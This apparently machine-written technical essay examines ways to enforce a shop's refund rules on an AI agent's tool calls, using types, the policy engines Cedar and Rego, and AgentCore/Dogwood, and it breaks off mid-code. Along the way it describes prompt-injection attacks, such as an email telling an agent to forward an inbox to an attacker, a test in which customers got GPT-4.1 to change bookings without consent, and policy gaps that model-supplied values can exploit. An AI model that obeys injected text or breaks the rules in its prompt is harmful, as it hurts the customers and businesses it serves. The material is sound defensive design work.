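The paper says agents completed a comparable number of tasks with TACIT and with CaMeL, a system that tracks data while a program runs. That description is too favorable to TACIT for o4-mini-high, which completed 52.9% of the office tasks with TACIT and 81.4% with CaMeL. Gemini did much better with TACIT on travel tasks, completing 64.3% of them compared with 1.4% with CaMeL.

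### The cost of writing typed programs

Agents performed about as well writing Scala as they did without it. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer, three models solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues credit the structured results and the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software bugs to fix, MiniMax solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without. A typical program took less than a second to compile, and *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that capture checking accounted for less than 15% of the compile time for Scala's standard library.

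These benchmarks did not test authorization. For example, the airline function `cancelReservation(reservationId: String)` accepted any customer's reservation number. The airline's policy was in the prompt, so a program could violate the policy and still compile.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, found a larger loss in performance. In its system, the model's code becomes part of a running program at the point where the program needs a result. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 τ²-bench tasks this way, compared with 90.0% using ordinary tool calls. The compiler rejected 22.4% of its code on retail tasks, whereas in the TACIT tests at most 7.9% of programs needed another try. The loss therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and on how the system uses the language.

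Eight of 1,898 AgentDojo attacks also succeeded against LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues note that well-typed code is not necessarily correct, and that the types do not stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability the task needs.

### Putting a sum in a type

Capture sets contain no numbers, so they cannot enforce R3, the $500 limit on the amount and store credit together. A refinement type can, because it adds a condition to an ordinary type. *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (2026) builds such types into Scala's type checker. For example, `Int with x % 2 == 0` requires `x` to be even. In that style, R3 might look like this:

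```scala
def refund(amount: Int, credit: Int with amount + credit <= 500): Unit
```

The compiler would accept `refund(100, 300)` and reject `refund(400, 300)`. When it does not know the numbers, it has to reason from the surrounding code:

```scala
// accepted
if amount <= 300 && credit <= 200 then refund(amount, credit)

// rejected
if amount <= 300 && credit <= 250 then refund(amount, credit)
```

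For the first line, it has to prove that

amount ≤ 300 and credit ≤ 200 ⇒ amount + credit ≤ 500.

This holds because 300 + 200 = 500. The second line allows a total of $550. In general, one refinement type can be used where another is expected if every value of the first also belongs to the second. *An Introduction to Liquid Haskell* (2017) describes a system that checks this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas hold.

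The program still needs the `if` at run time, because it may read the price from a database or get an amount from the model while it is running. The refinement type ensures that the program cannot call `refund` without making this comparison. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes the same technique for the software that forwards an agent's tool calls, which would then reject any call outside a declared set of capabilities.

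R4 could work the same way, by comparing the refund amount with the price paid. R6 is harder because a program could check the date just before midnight on day 30 and issue the refund on day 31. The refund function therefore has to check the clock itself.

*Refinement-Types Driven Development* (2025) tried the technique and concluded that "the tooling is not ready for widespread use". *Soteria* (2026) instead uses Dafny, an established verification language, to check an agent's plan before it runs. *Soteria* proves that every tool call meets its stated conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every possible run obeys the policy. The proof relies on a description of what each tool returns, so these guarantees may not hold if a description is wrong.

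### Putting an order of steps in a type

R8 requires an identity check before a refund. Typestate is a way of making the operations on an object depend on its current state. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Typestate via Revocable Capabilities*, represent each state by a capability. For example, opening a file gives the program a capability to write to it, and closing the file takes that capability away. A simple version for R8 could look like this:

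```scala
class Session:
  type Verified   // proof that this customer passed the check

def verifyIdentity(s: Session): Option[s.Verified] = ...
def refund(s: Session, amount: Int)(proof: s.Verified): Unit = ...

// accepted
verifyIdentity(session) match
  case Some(proof) => refund(session, 120)(proof)
  case None        => reply("We could not confirm your identity.")

// rejected: there is no proof
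refund(session, 120)
```

If `verifyIdentity` is the only way to create a proof, a program that skips the check will not compile. The type `s.Verified` belongs to one session, so a proof from another customer's session has the wrong type. The result of the check is known only at run time, so the program needs code for both passing and failing.

A program can reuse a proof of identity throughout a session, but an approval under R9 should cover only one refund. Ordinary types would let the program use that approval twice. In Jia and colleagues' system, a function can revoke a capability it receives, and the compiler then rejects any later use of it, even under another name. A refund function could therefore revoke its approval to prevent a second refund. The system is a prototype and has no full proof that its guarantees hold.

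Session types apply the same idea to the order of messages between two programs. `Send[String, Recv[Int, End]]` means that one side sends text, receives a number and stops. The other side has the matching type, which receives text, sends a number and stops. For R8, the type would allow a refund message only after the identity check had reported success.

This works when a compiler can check both programs, but no compiler can check a model that chooses one tool call at a time. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) therefore checks the protocol in advance and enforces it on the model at run time. In one example, a refund agent must verify the customer, propose a refund and wait for a person to approve it. Concordat rejects a modified version called `FastRefundAgent` as soon as the developer defines it, because that version could skip these steps. During the conversation, the model receives only the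 tools that the current step allows.

Sikaroudi tested the system on 50 airline tasks with simulated customers who at first refused to confirm changes. With ordinary tool access, GPT-4.1 changed bookings without the required "yes" in 13 tasks. With Concordat, it never did, but this was guaranteed because Concordat and the scoring used the same test for a "yes". GPT-4.1 completed 22 tasks with Concordat and 20 without it. The 13 failures are more informative, since they show how easily customers can get a model to break a rule in its prompt.

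### The twelve rules as types

Types can also help with R10, which requires the destination to come from the order record. In a JSON tool call, the model writes every argument as text, whereas a program can pass the destination straight from the order record to the refund function. If that function takes a `PaymentMethod` that only the record can create, the agent cannot substitute an account number from a message.

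With types like these, the shop could divide the rules as follows:

| Rule | What the types could require | What still has to happen at run time |
|---|---|---|
| R1, R3 | Amounts within the limits | Compare amounts that the compiler does not know |
| R2 | A separate type for each payment method | Convert any text from the model into one of those types |
| R4 | A comparison with the price paid | Read the price and compare |
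| R5 | A handle for the order | Find the customer's orders |
| R6 | A delivery date | Check the clock when the refund is made |
| R7 | A call to the limit checker | Keep the shared total |
| R8 | Proof of an identity check | Check the customer's identity |
| R9, R12 | A person's decision, usable once | Get the decision |
| R10 | A `PaymentMethod` from the order record | Read the record |
| R11 | Wrapped customer data | Control who can see the unwrapped data |

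R7 still needs the shared total described earlier, since two programs can each stay under $1,000 and together exceed it.

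## Writing rules for a policy engine

Order handles and typed functions put the shop's rules inside its own program, where an auditor has to search for them. A policy engine uses rules kept outside the application's code to decide whether to allow a request. The shop's software queries the engine before every refund, and people can read and edit the rules without changing the refund tool.

Cedar is a language AWS developed for writing authorization rules. It replaces permission checks written into application code. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a to-do list application that tests for administrators, owners, readers and editors in four nested conditions. A programmer can easily drop a `not` from code like this, and has to edit it in several places to add a new kind of user.

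### How an engine decides

A policy engine receives a description of the request. In Cedar, the description has four parts: the principal, the action, the resource and the context, which holds other relevant facts, such as the time. For a refund, the principal is the customer who logged in, the action is `issue_refund`, the resource is the order, and the context includes the amounts. The engine returns allow or deny, and the enforcement point then runs or blocks the call.

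Each Cedar policy starts with `permit` or `forbid` and may add conditions. If *P* is the set of permit policies that match the request and *F* is the set of matching forbid policies, then

allow ⇔ *P* ≠ ∅ and *F* = ∅.

With no policies, Cedar denies every request, and one matching `forbid` overrides any number of permits. The shop could permit refunds in general and forbid them for accounts under investigation for fraud, and the order of the two policies would not matter. Cedar has no general loops, and a policy cannot change data or remember earlier requests. Every decision therefore finishes, and the same request with the same data always gets the same answer. Cutler and colleagues proved the main properties of this design in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and found several bugs while doing so.

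Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a more general engine. Its language, Rego, extends the older query language Datalog to structured documents such as JSON, according to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*. The application sends a document called `input`, and the rules can also read documents stored under `data`. Rego has no built-in allow or deny decision, so the policy author defines a value, usually named `allow`, and the application has to request that value and enforce it.

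### Adding two amounts

R3 limits the amount and the store credit together to $500. In Cedar, with sums in cents, it could look like this:

```cedar
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.amount + context.store_credit <= 50000
};
```

The Rego version is just as short:

```rego
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
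  input.amount + input.store_credit <= 50000
}
```

If the agent requests a $120 refund and a $30 store credit, the sum is 15,000 cents, so the Cedar policy matches and Rego's `allow` becomes true. If the agent then requests $400 and $300, which the JSON Schema accepted, the sum is 70,000 cents. Cedar denies the request because no permit matches, and Rego's `allow` keeps its default value of false because the condition fails.

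The shop has to use cents because Cedar can add whole numbers but not decimals, though it can compare decimals with methods such as `lessThan`. The refund schema declares both sums as `number`, which permits decimals, so the shop would have to change them to `integer` and convert its limits to cents.

### Who supplies the price

R4 limits the refund to what the customer paid. In each language this takes one more condition:

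```
Cedar:  context.amount <= resource.paid
Rego:   input.amount <= data.orders[input.order_id].paid
```

Both prices come from the shop's records, not from the model. For Cedar, the shop's software reads the order number in the tool call, looks up the order and gives the engine an `Order` record with the price in its `paid` field. The record can also include the order's owner, so `resource.customer == principal` would enforce R5. For OPA, the shop can load its orders into `data` in advance or send the relevant order with each request.

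The `order_total` shortcut from earlier, which compares the refund with a total that the model writes, is no safer in a policy engine. Here are two requests for an order that cost $120:

| Refund | Total written by the model | Rule using the model's total | Rule using the shop's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $120 | Allow | Allow |
| $500 | $900 | Allow | Deny |

R3 doesn't have this problem, even though the model writes both of its numbers, because the refund tool pays out exactly those amounts. A false `order_total`, by contrast, changes the decision without changing the payment.

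A trusted source can also supply the wrong fact. If `paid` always holds the original price, the agent can refund $120 on the same order four times, and every request satisfies R4. The shop could instead supply a `refundable` field, the price minus any refunds already made. It would need to update that field in the same step that pays each refund, so a copy of the orders that OPA refreshes once an hour would be too old.

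The shop should also keep the model's arguments separate from its own facts when it builds the request. If its software copies all the arguments into the context next to its own field `identity_verified`, a model that adds an argument with that name might overwrite the shop's value. Putting the arguments in their own record, such as `context.input`, removes this risk.

### When a fact is missing

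Suppose the lookup fails and the engine receives no order record. Cedar cannot read `paid`, so the policy produces an error. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error. With R4 written as a condition on a permit, this is safe, because the permit no longer counts and Cedar denies the refund. But the shop might have written it as a prohibition:

```cedar
forbid (
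  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when { context.amount > resource.paid };
```

Now the error removes the prohibition, and any broader permit lets the refund through.

R3 can fail in the same way. Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits and returns an error if a sum is too large to fit. If R3 were a `forbid` policy, a call with an amount of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 and a store credit of 1 would trigger this error, and Cedar would skip the policy. The schema's limits on the two values prevent this, provided the call is validated before Cedar evaluates it.

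Rego has a similar trap. A reference to a missing order is undefined rather than an error, so the condition that contains it does not hold. If the shop writes a `deny` rule for refunds above the price and allows any refund when `not deny` is true, a missing order leaves `deny` undefined, which makes `not deny` true, and the refund goes through.

Writing each limit as a condition for permission avoids these cases, but every permit that covers refunds must then repeat the limit, since Cedar needs only one matching permit to allow a request. Alternatively, the shop can keep its prohibitions and refuse any request that causes an error. According to Cutler and colleagues, Cedar returns its decision with a list of the policies that failed, which the enforcement point can check.

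Cedar's validator catches many other mistakes before a policy goes into use. It checks each policy against a schema of the application's records and actions, and rejects misspelled fields and comparisons between incompatible types. This schema is separate from the JSON Schema for the tool call.

### What Cedar gave up

Rego can express rules that Cedar cannot. If `issue_refund` took a list of items, each with its own amount, Rego could add them up:

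```rego
sum([item.amount | some item in input.items]) <= 50000
```

Cedar can test whether a list contains certain values but cannot loop through it to calculate a total. The shop's software would have to calculate the total and pass it in, which moves part of the rule back into the application. *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar*, by Styra, the company that created OPA, argues for Rego, citing Cedar's lack of iteration and helper functions and its restriction to yes-or-no decisions. A Rego rule could return "needs approval", which would suit R9.

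Rego also has built-in functions for arithmetic, text and other tasks, listed in Open Policy Agent's language reference. Some get information from outside the request. `time.now_ns` reads the clock and `http.send` calls another server, so a Rego rule could fetch the price for R4 itself. But the decision would then depend on whether that server was working, and a later test with the same input might give a different answer. A Cedar policy has to receive such facts from the application.

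In return for these restrictions, a program can answer questions about all the requests a Cedar policy might ever receive. A compiler turns the policy into a logical formula, and an SMT solver searches for a request that fits it. To compare two versions of a policy, the solver looks for a request that one allows and the other does not. Suppose a developer rewrites R3 like this:

```
before:  context.amount + context.store_credit <= 50000
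after:   context.amount <= 50000 - context.store_credit
```

The solver would find that the two lines are not equivalent. With a large enough negative store credit, the subtraction in the second version exceeds 64 bits and causes an error, while the addition in the first still works. The difference is harmless in the shop because the schema forbids negative credit, but few reviewers would have noticed it.

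Cutler and colleagues designed the translation so that the solver never misses a real difference, never reports a false one and can always reach an answer. On their three sample applications, a comparison took 75 milliseconds on average. Rego builds on Datalog, and no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of Datalog programs. Rego's running time is also harder to predict. Cutler and colleagues say that typical Cedar policies run in time proportional to their size, while Rego takes exponential time in the worst case but is usually much faster than that.

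AWS made a similar trade-off when it wanted rules about an agent's earlier calls. It put them in a separate language, Dogwood, because Cedar's analysis tools do not support such rules (InfoQ, 2026).

### Comparisons of the engines

Cutler and colleagues timed Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA on three applications. OpenFGA decides access from stored relationships such as "Ana can view this folder". Cedar was 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego and 29 to 35 times as fast as OpenFGA. On a model of shared folders, Cedar's median time rose from 4 to 5 microseconds as the data grew, while Rego's rose from 76 to 676.

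Cedar's developers ran this comparison, and the three applications they used suit Cedar. All three depend on groups inside groups, which Cedar handles directly, while the Rego versions had to search the whole structure for each request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that computing group membership in advance would help Rego a lot. Speed should matter little in the shop's choice, because the refund rules involve no groups and even 676 microseconds is negligible next to the time a language model takes to write a tool call.

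Security is a better reason to compare policy languages. In 2024 AWS paid the security firm Trail of Bits to assess Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA. According to *Comparative Assessment via Threat Model*, a forum post about the work, Trail of Bits modeled a generic system that uses a policy language, listed the threats to it, and judged how well each language reduced them. This analysis was done on paper, but another security firm, Doyensec, later turned many of the threats into automated tests, which Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* describes.

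| | Rego | Cedar | OpenFGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 7 | 17 | 17 |
| Failed | 18 | 4 | 6 |
| Did not apply | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Most of Rego's failures come from its flexibility. Its rules can misbehave on undefined values, and some of its built-in functions reach the network or give varying results. Cedar failed a test of whether its validator catches overflow and missing records, the two errors that can disable a prohibition.

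The totals exaggerate how much Doyensec measured. Five of Rego's failures and three of Cedar's are predictions rather than test results. Rego also failed a speed test with 1,000 sets but passed the same test with 10,000 and 100,000, which suggests the timings are unreliable. Teleport funded the work, included its own product in the table, and advises readers against using the results to compare engines. Developers can still use the individual failures as a list of things to test.

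### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy

AWS sells a service that applies Cedar to agents' tool calls. It became generally available on March 3, 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The agent reaches its MCP tools through a gateway, which checks every call against the customer's policies before passing it on. Once a policy engine is attached, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits.

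The developer does not have to describe the tools to Cedar by hand. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains how the service generates a Cedar schema from the gateway's list of MCP tools. Each tool becomes an action, and its arguments appear under `context.input` with these types:

| JSON Schema | Cedar |
|---|---|
| `string` | String |
| `integer` | Long (a 64-bit whole number) |
| `boolean` | Bool |
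| `number` | Decimal |

The last row brings back the problem with R3. If the shop keeps `"type": "number"`, Cedar receives two decimals that it cannot add. With whole cents, the policy works:

```cedar
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource is AgentCore::Gateway
)
when {
  context.input.amount + context.input.store_credit <= 50000
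};
```

Facts about the principal come from the login token, a signed record that an identity service issues. Its entries, called claims, can include a user name or role, and a policy reads them as tags on the principal. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, one policy allows bulk discounts only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a claim, so the model cannot alter it, while the quantity comes from the tool call. Only callers who log in with such a token have tags, and a caller that uses an AWS identity has just an identifier.

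The gateway also uses the policies to decide which tools to show. When the agent asks for the tool list, the arguments of any future call are unknown, so Cedar evaluates each policy as far as it can without them, which is called partial evaluation. Suppose the shop permits refunds only if the principal's role is "support" and the amount is at most $500. For a principal with another role, the policy cannot match whatever the amount, so the gateway leaves the refund tool off the list. The gateway would also deny any call that principal made to the tool, since hiding it would not be enough by itself.

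R4 cannot be written as a Cedar rule in this service. *Schema constraints* says policies may read only `context.input` from the context, and may not define new kinds of record or add custom attributes to a user. The resource is always the gateway itself, never an order. A policy can therefore compare the refund with an `order_total` that the model wrote, but not with the price in the shop's database. For the same reason, it cannot look up an order's owner for R5. The shop would have to check both rules in the refund tool, behind the gateway.

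Dogwood, which the service now supports alongside Cedar, offers a partial way around this. In an example from AWS, the agent may transfer funds only to an account that appeared in the result of an earlier balance query. Similarly, a rule could require `order_total` to match the total that `get_order` returned for that order.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether policies can use the current time. *Schema constraints* limits conditions to the tool's arguments, but *Temporal policies* mentions conditions on the current time, `context.system.now`. The article on why AWS chose Cedar uses that value to forbid refunds more than 90 days after the order date. A shop that needs R6 should test whether its gateway accepts such a rule. AWS's example has a more serious flaw, because it reads the order date from `context.input`. If the model writes that argument and supplies a recent date,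 the rule would not block a refund on an old order.

### Progent

Cedar's designers had ordinary applications in mind, but other researchers have built rule languages specifically for agents. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fixed policy is either too broad or too narrow for an agent that handles many different tasks. Its system therefore has a language model write a policy for each task and revise it as the agent works, while ordinary software enforces the current version.

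A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. Slightly simplified, a rule for one refund might be:

```
allow issue_refund when { order_id == "A-1042", amount <= 120 }
```

Progent checks forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. A blocked call can end the run, go to the user for a decision, or return a message that helps the agent try something else.

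A condition can compare a value with a constant, look it up in a list, match a text pattern or check the length of an array. Each condition covers a single argument, and the language does not support addition. Shi and colleagues implemented the rules in JSON Schema, so R3 has the same limit here as it did in JSON Schema. R2 can be written as two rules, one for each payment method.

R4 is possible indirectly. After the agent looks up the order and learns that it cost $120, the model can add `amount <= 120` to the policy. This turns a rule about the shop's records into a fixed limit, but it relies on the model to notice the price and write the limit correctly.

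Attackers may be able to influence the policy because the model revising it reads text they wrote. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, where the tasks are to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to `eve@evil.com`, and the model may respond by proposing a rule that allows `send_email`.

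Progent compares every proposed policy *P*′ with the current policy *P*. An SMT solver checks whether

for every call *c*, *P*′ allows *c* ⇒ *P* allows *c*.

A solver checks whether the new policy permits any call that the old one didn't. If it doesn't, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. Even a legitimate request to post on Slack needs approval, because it adds a tool. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can shrink but not grow. The solver catches permissions that the model adds, but not limits that the model never wrote, such as `amount <= 120`.

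Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of prompt injection attacks, with GPT-4o both as the agent and as the writer of policies:

| Benchmark | Successful attacks without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many tasks as before, although Progent did less well in Suresh and Gao's tests of AgentCap.

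In the main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the improvement came from the policies the model wrote. The first policy alone, written before the agent had read any hostile text, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so this review may be practical for a personal assistant.

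*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on error-prone, handwritten policies, and that hostile tool results may cause an update to relax those policies. The solver guards against this relaxation only if the person approving expansions reviews them carefully.

A more basic obstacle for the shop is that Progent assumes the user is honest and derives the first policy from the user's request. The shop's user is the customer, so if a customer asks for an undeserved refund, the model might write a policy that allows it. The shop would need what Shi and colleagues call generic policies, which people write in advance and no task can override. These could enforce R1 and R2, but the shop would still need another check for R3.

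### A permission layer with budgets

*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) describes a permission layer with a wider range of rules. A rule can limit a single argument, relate several arguments, or set a budget for calls, retries or cost. A sample rule allows at most ten shell commands a minute. The layer can allow a call, deny it, ask for approval or alter it, for example by removing a password from the output.

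The rules that relate arguments are either conditions, where one argument determines which values another may take, or exclusions, where two arguments may not appear together. R2 fits this description, but R3 requires a sum, which none of the sample rules contains.

A call needs approval when its risk score reaches a threshold *τ*:

*w*ₜ · *r*(tool) + *w*ₐ · *r*(arguments) + *w*_c · *r*(context) ≥ *τ*

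Each *r* is a risk rating and each *w* is a weight. R9 is easier to audit as written, because a supervisor can check a $200 limit without knowing any weights.

Sigdel and Baral tested five sets of rules, each stricter than the last. They replayed recorded sequences of tool calls on simulated tools, made 20% of the eligible calls unsafe, and added faults such as timeouts. They ran each set of rules on five groups of tasks at three levels of faults, with three repetitions, for a total of 225 runs.

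| Rules in force | Unsafe calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Schema checks | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Also a list of permitted tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Also argument limits and budgets | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Also approvals and redaction | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Argument limits and budgets account for nearly all the improvement. The further gain from approvals and redaction is not statistically significant. Stricter rules also reduced repeated calls from 3.8 to 1.4 times the minimum number.

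The zero score for schema checks is suspicious because Sigdel and Baral's list of unsafe changes includes invalid arguments that a working validator would reject, such as "fast" where a tool expects a number of milliseconds. Either the score left out these calls or the schema check did not cover them, so the result is weak evidence about what schemas can prevent.

Strict rules would probably reduce task completion less with a real agent than they did in this experiment, which replayed recorded calls without a language model. An agent can often read an error message and choose a safer call, which is why both Progent and this layer explain their refusals. Even without any rules, only about a third of the tasks succeeded, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how much work a real agent would finish.

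The layer's detector for leaked secrets found 87.5% of the secrets the researchers had planted, but only about one in six of its warnings was correct. A shop that relied on it for R11 would miss some leaks and hold back many harmless replies.

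## Rules about time and earlier calls

R6 to R9 depend on the current time and on what the agent and other people have already done. No single tool call contains these facts. The time is easier to supply because every server has a clock.

### Thirty days from delivery

R6 allows a refund only within 30 days of delivery. If the shop runs Cedar itself and gives it the order record and the current time, the rule takes one condition:

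```cedar
context.now <= resource.delivered.offset(duration("30d"))
```

`offset` adds a length of time to a date. For a kettle delivered at noon on June 1, the condition holds until noon on July 1.

AWS's pages disagreed about whether policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore can read the clock, but AWS's *Policy authoring guide* has a whole group of examples that do so. The harder part is getting a date to compare it with. AWS's 90-day refund rule takes that date from the tool call and forbids a refund when this is true:

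```cedar
context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.system.now
```

Suppose a customer ordered on January 1 and asks for a refund on June 1. If the model gives the true order date, the limit passed on April 1 and the rule blocks the refund. If the model gives May 15 instead, the limit moves to August 13 and the refund goes through. AWS notes in the same article that the model supplies tool inputs, yet concludes that this rule denies any refund more than 90 days after the order. The rule may also fail validation, because `offset` works only on dates and AWS's page on schema constraints lists no date type for tool arguments.

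Dogwood, AWS's language for rules about earlier calls, offers a way around both problems. The shop's `get_order` tool can do the date arithmetic from the order record and return a field named `refundable`. The policy then requires a recent "yes" for the same order (with AWS's long action names shortened):

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 5m Action::"get_order"::response{
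    eventResource: resource,
    input.order_id: context.input.order_id,
    output.refundable: true
  }
};
```

The gateway searches the session's recorded events for a matching result from the last five minutes. A refund can therefore go through up to five minutes after that result, which few shops would mind.

### Time zones

AgentCore gives policies the time in UTC and does not convert time zones, according to AWS's *時間型政策支援*, the Chinese version of its page on time-based rules. Suppose a shop allows refunds for 30 days. A parcel arrives in Los Angeles at 6 p.m. on June 1, and the customer asks for a refund at 8 p.m. on July 1. A rule that counts 30 periods of 24 hours refuses the refund because the limit passed two hours earlier, even though it is still day 30 on the customer's calendar. The shop has to choose which way to count. If it chooses calendar days, it can work out the deadline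 in the customer's time zone when the parcel arrives and store it in UTC, so that the policy only has to compare two times.

Rules based on opening hours are harder to write. AWS advises developers to convert local hours to UTC before writing the policy. But a shop open from 9 to 5 in New York is open from 14:00 to 22:00 UTC in winter and from 13:00 to 21:00 in summer, so a fixed UTC rule is an hour off for part of the year. Policies also cannot test for weekends or public holidays, as AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains.

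### When time passes between check and payment

R6's deadline can pass between the check and the payment, especially when R9 makes a $300 refund wait for a supervisor. The enforcement point therefore has to check the time again after the approval. The shop could instead apply the deadline to the time of the customer's request, which would be fairer to customers who wait for a supervisor. It would then need its own record of that time, because the model could misstate it.

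An approval can also expire between the check and the payment. Suppose an approval lasts 30 minutes, the policy engine checks it at minute 29, and a slow connection delays the payment until minute 31. Moving the check closer to the payment makes this less likely, but it can still happen as long as they are separate steps. The shop could send the expiry time with the payment instruction and have the payment service refuse any instruction that arrives late. Or it could accept a short delay and mark the approval as used when the check passes, which also prevents another call from using it in the meantime.

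### Three refunds of $400

R7 limits a customer to $1,000 in any 24 hours. Suppose a customer asks for $400 on each of three orders in one afternoon. A supervisor who approves them separately may not notice the total:

| Refund | Total before | Total after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $0 | $400 | Allow |
| $400 | $400 | $800 | Allow |
| $400 | $800 | $1,200 | Deny |

In Dogwood, with amounts in cents, the rule could look like this:

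```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long). (
    (sum x for (x: Long), (p: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 24h (
        Action::"issue_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.amount: x
        } && tp(p)
      )
    )) == spent && spent > 100000
  )
};
```

The policy adds up the `amount` of every refund request in the past 24 hours, including the current one. `p` stands for the moment of each request, so two refunds of the same size count separately. The 24-hour window moves forward with the current time, as R7 requires.

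AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether denied requests count toward such limits. *Authoring temporal policies* says the gateway records a request event "for each authorized request" and records a denied call as an error. The article on natural-language authoring says denied attempts do count. If they do, a request for $100 after the third refund above would fail even though the customer had received only $800. A shop should test which behavior it gets.

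In Dogwood, an interpreter evaluates the condition against the recorded events and puts the answer in a Cedar context field, and Cedar then makes the decision as usual (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). Every valid Cedar policy is therefore a valid Dogwood policy. But without Cedar's analysis tools, a developer who rewrites R7 cannot automatically compare the old and new versions, as was possible for R3. NVIDIA faces the same trade-off in OpenShell, its sandbox for agents. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives both policy comparison and a path to temporal policies as reasons for adopting Cedar, but policy comparison is not available for Dogwood's temporal rules.

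### Two refunds at the same time

The table above assumes that the refunds arrive one after another. Agents can also send several tool calls at once. Suppose the customer has already received $400 and the agent sends two more refunds of $400 together:

| Step | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a total of $400 | |
| 2 | | Reads a total of $400 |
| 3 | $400 + $400 = $800, passes | |
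| 4 | | $400 + $400 = $800, passes |
| 5 | Pays $400 | |
| 6 | | Pays $400, which brings the total to $1,200 |

Each check was correct for the total it read. InfoQ reports a similar example from AWS, in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A Dogwood policy that sums `response` events allows all three, because none has finished when the checks run. If the policy sums `request` events instead, it denies the third transfer.

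In its own database, the shop can prevent this by reserving the money before it pays:

```
lock the customer's refund record
  total = refunds and reservations from the last 24 hours
  if total + amount > 1000: deny
  save a reservation for this amount
unlock the record

pay the refund
mark the reservation as paid
```

The second call now waits for the lock and then reads a total of $800, so the shop denies it. The lock covers only the check and the reservation, so a slow bank does not hold up the customer's other calls.

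If the bank reports that it rejected the payment, the shop can cancel the reservation. A timeout is harder to handle, because the money may have gone out. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) describes a runtime that records a reservation before each tool runs, so an agent cannot repeat a one-time operation while its outcome is unknown. *Agenra* is stricter. It counts a call against its quota before the tool runs and never restores the quota, even if the tool fails. For a task that permits one email, this prevents a second copy of a message that may already have arrived. Under R7, however, two failed payments of $400 would leave an honest customer with only $200 of the limit. The shop can reduce this problem by numbering each refund and using a payment service that treats a repeated number as the same payment, so that a retry needs no second reservation.

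### Identity checks as two states

The two-state monitor for R8, which blocks refunds until an identity check succeeds, works like this:

| Current state | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not verified | Identity check succeeds | Move to "verified" |
| Not verified | Identity check fails | Stay in "not verified" |
| Not verified | Agent calls `issue_refund` | Block the call |
| Verified | Agent calls `issue_refund` | Continue to the other rules |

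The monitor must change state when the identity check succeeds, not when the agent calls it. In Dogwood, a rule that requires only `verify_identity::request` would accept a check that has started but not finished. A rule that requires only `verify_identity::response` would accept a check that the customer failed, so the rule must also require `output.verified: true`. AWS warns that the gateway records a response shortly after the call completes, so a refund sent immediately afterwards may fail, but the agent can try again.

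One pair of states is enough for a conversation with a single customer. A staff agent that serves several customers in one session needs a separate pair for each, or customer A's check would allow refunds for customer B. In AWS's bank example, the earlier check must be for the same account as the transfer. Sankar and colleagues' rules can limit their counts to events that share a principal, conversation or resource.

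Under R8 as written, the customer stays verified even if a later check fails. The shop may want a stricter rule that also requires that no check has failed since the last successful one. Dogwood's `since` operator can express this because it tests whether a condition has held continuously since an earlier event.

### Approval from a second person

R9 requires someone other than the requester to approve any refund above $200. This rule applies separation of duty, the principle that no one person should control every step of a sensitive action.

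AWS's bank example has a similar rule. A refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval for the same charge within the last 30 minutes. But the approval tool takes only the charge number, so the approval isn't tied to an amount. An approval meant for a $600 refund would also cover one of $2,500, the bank's limit for any refund. It could also be used for two refunds of the same charge within the 30 minutes.

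A separate AWS example makes approvals single-use by allowing a transfer only if no other transfer has completed since the approval. This rule has the same concurrency problem, because two transfers sent together can both pass if neither has completed when the gateway checks the other.

A safer version for the shop gives every approval a number, which the agent must include in the refund call:

```
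forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
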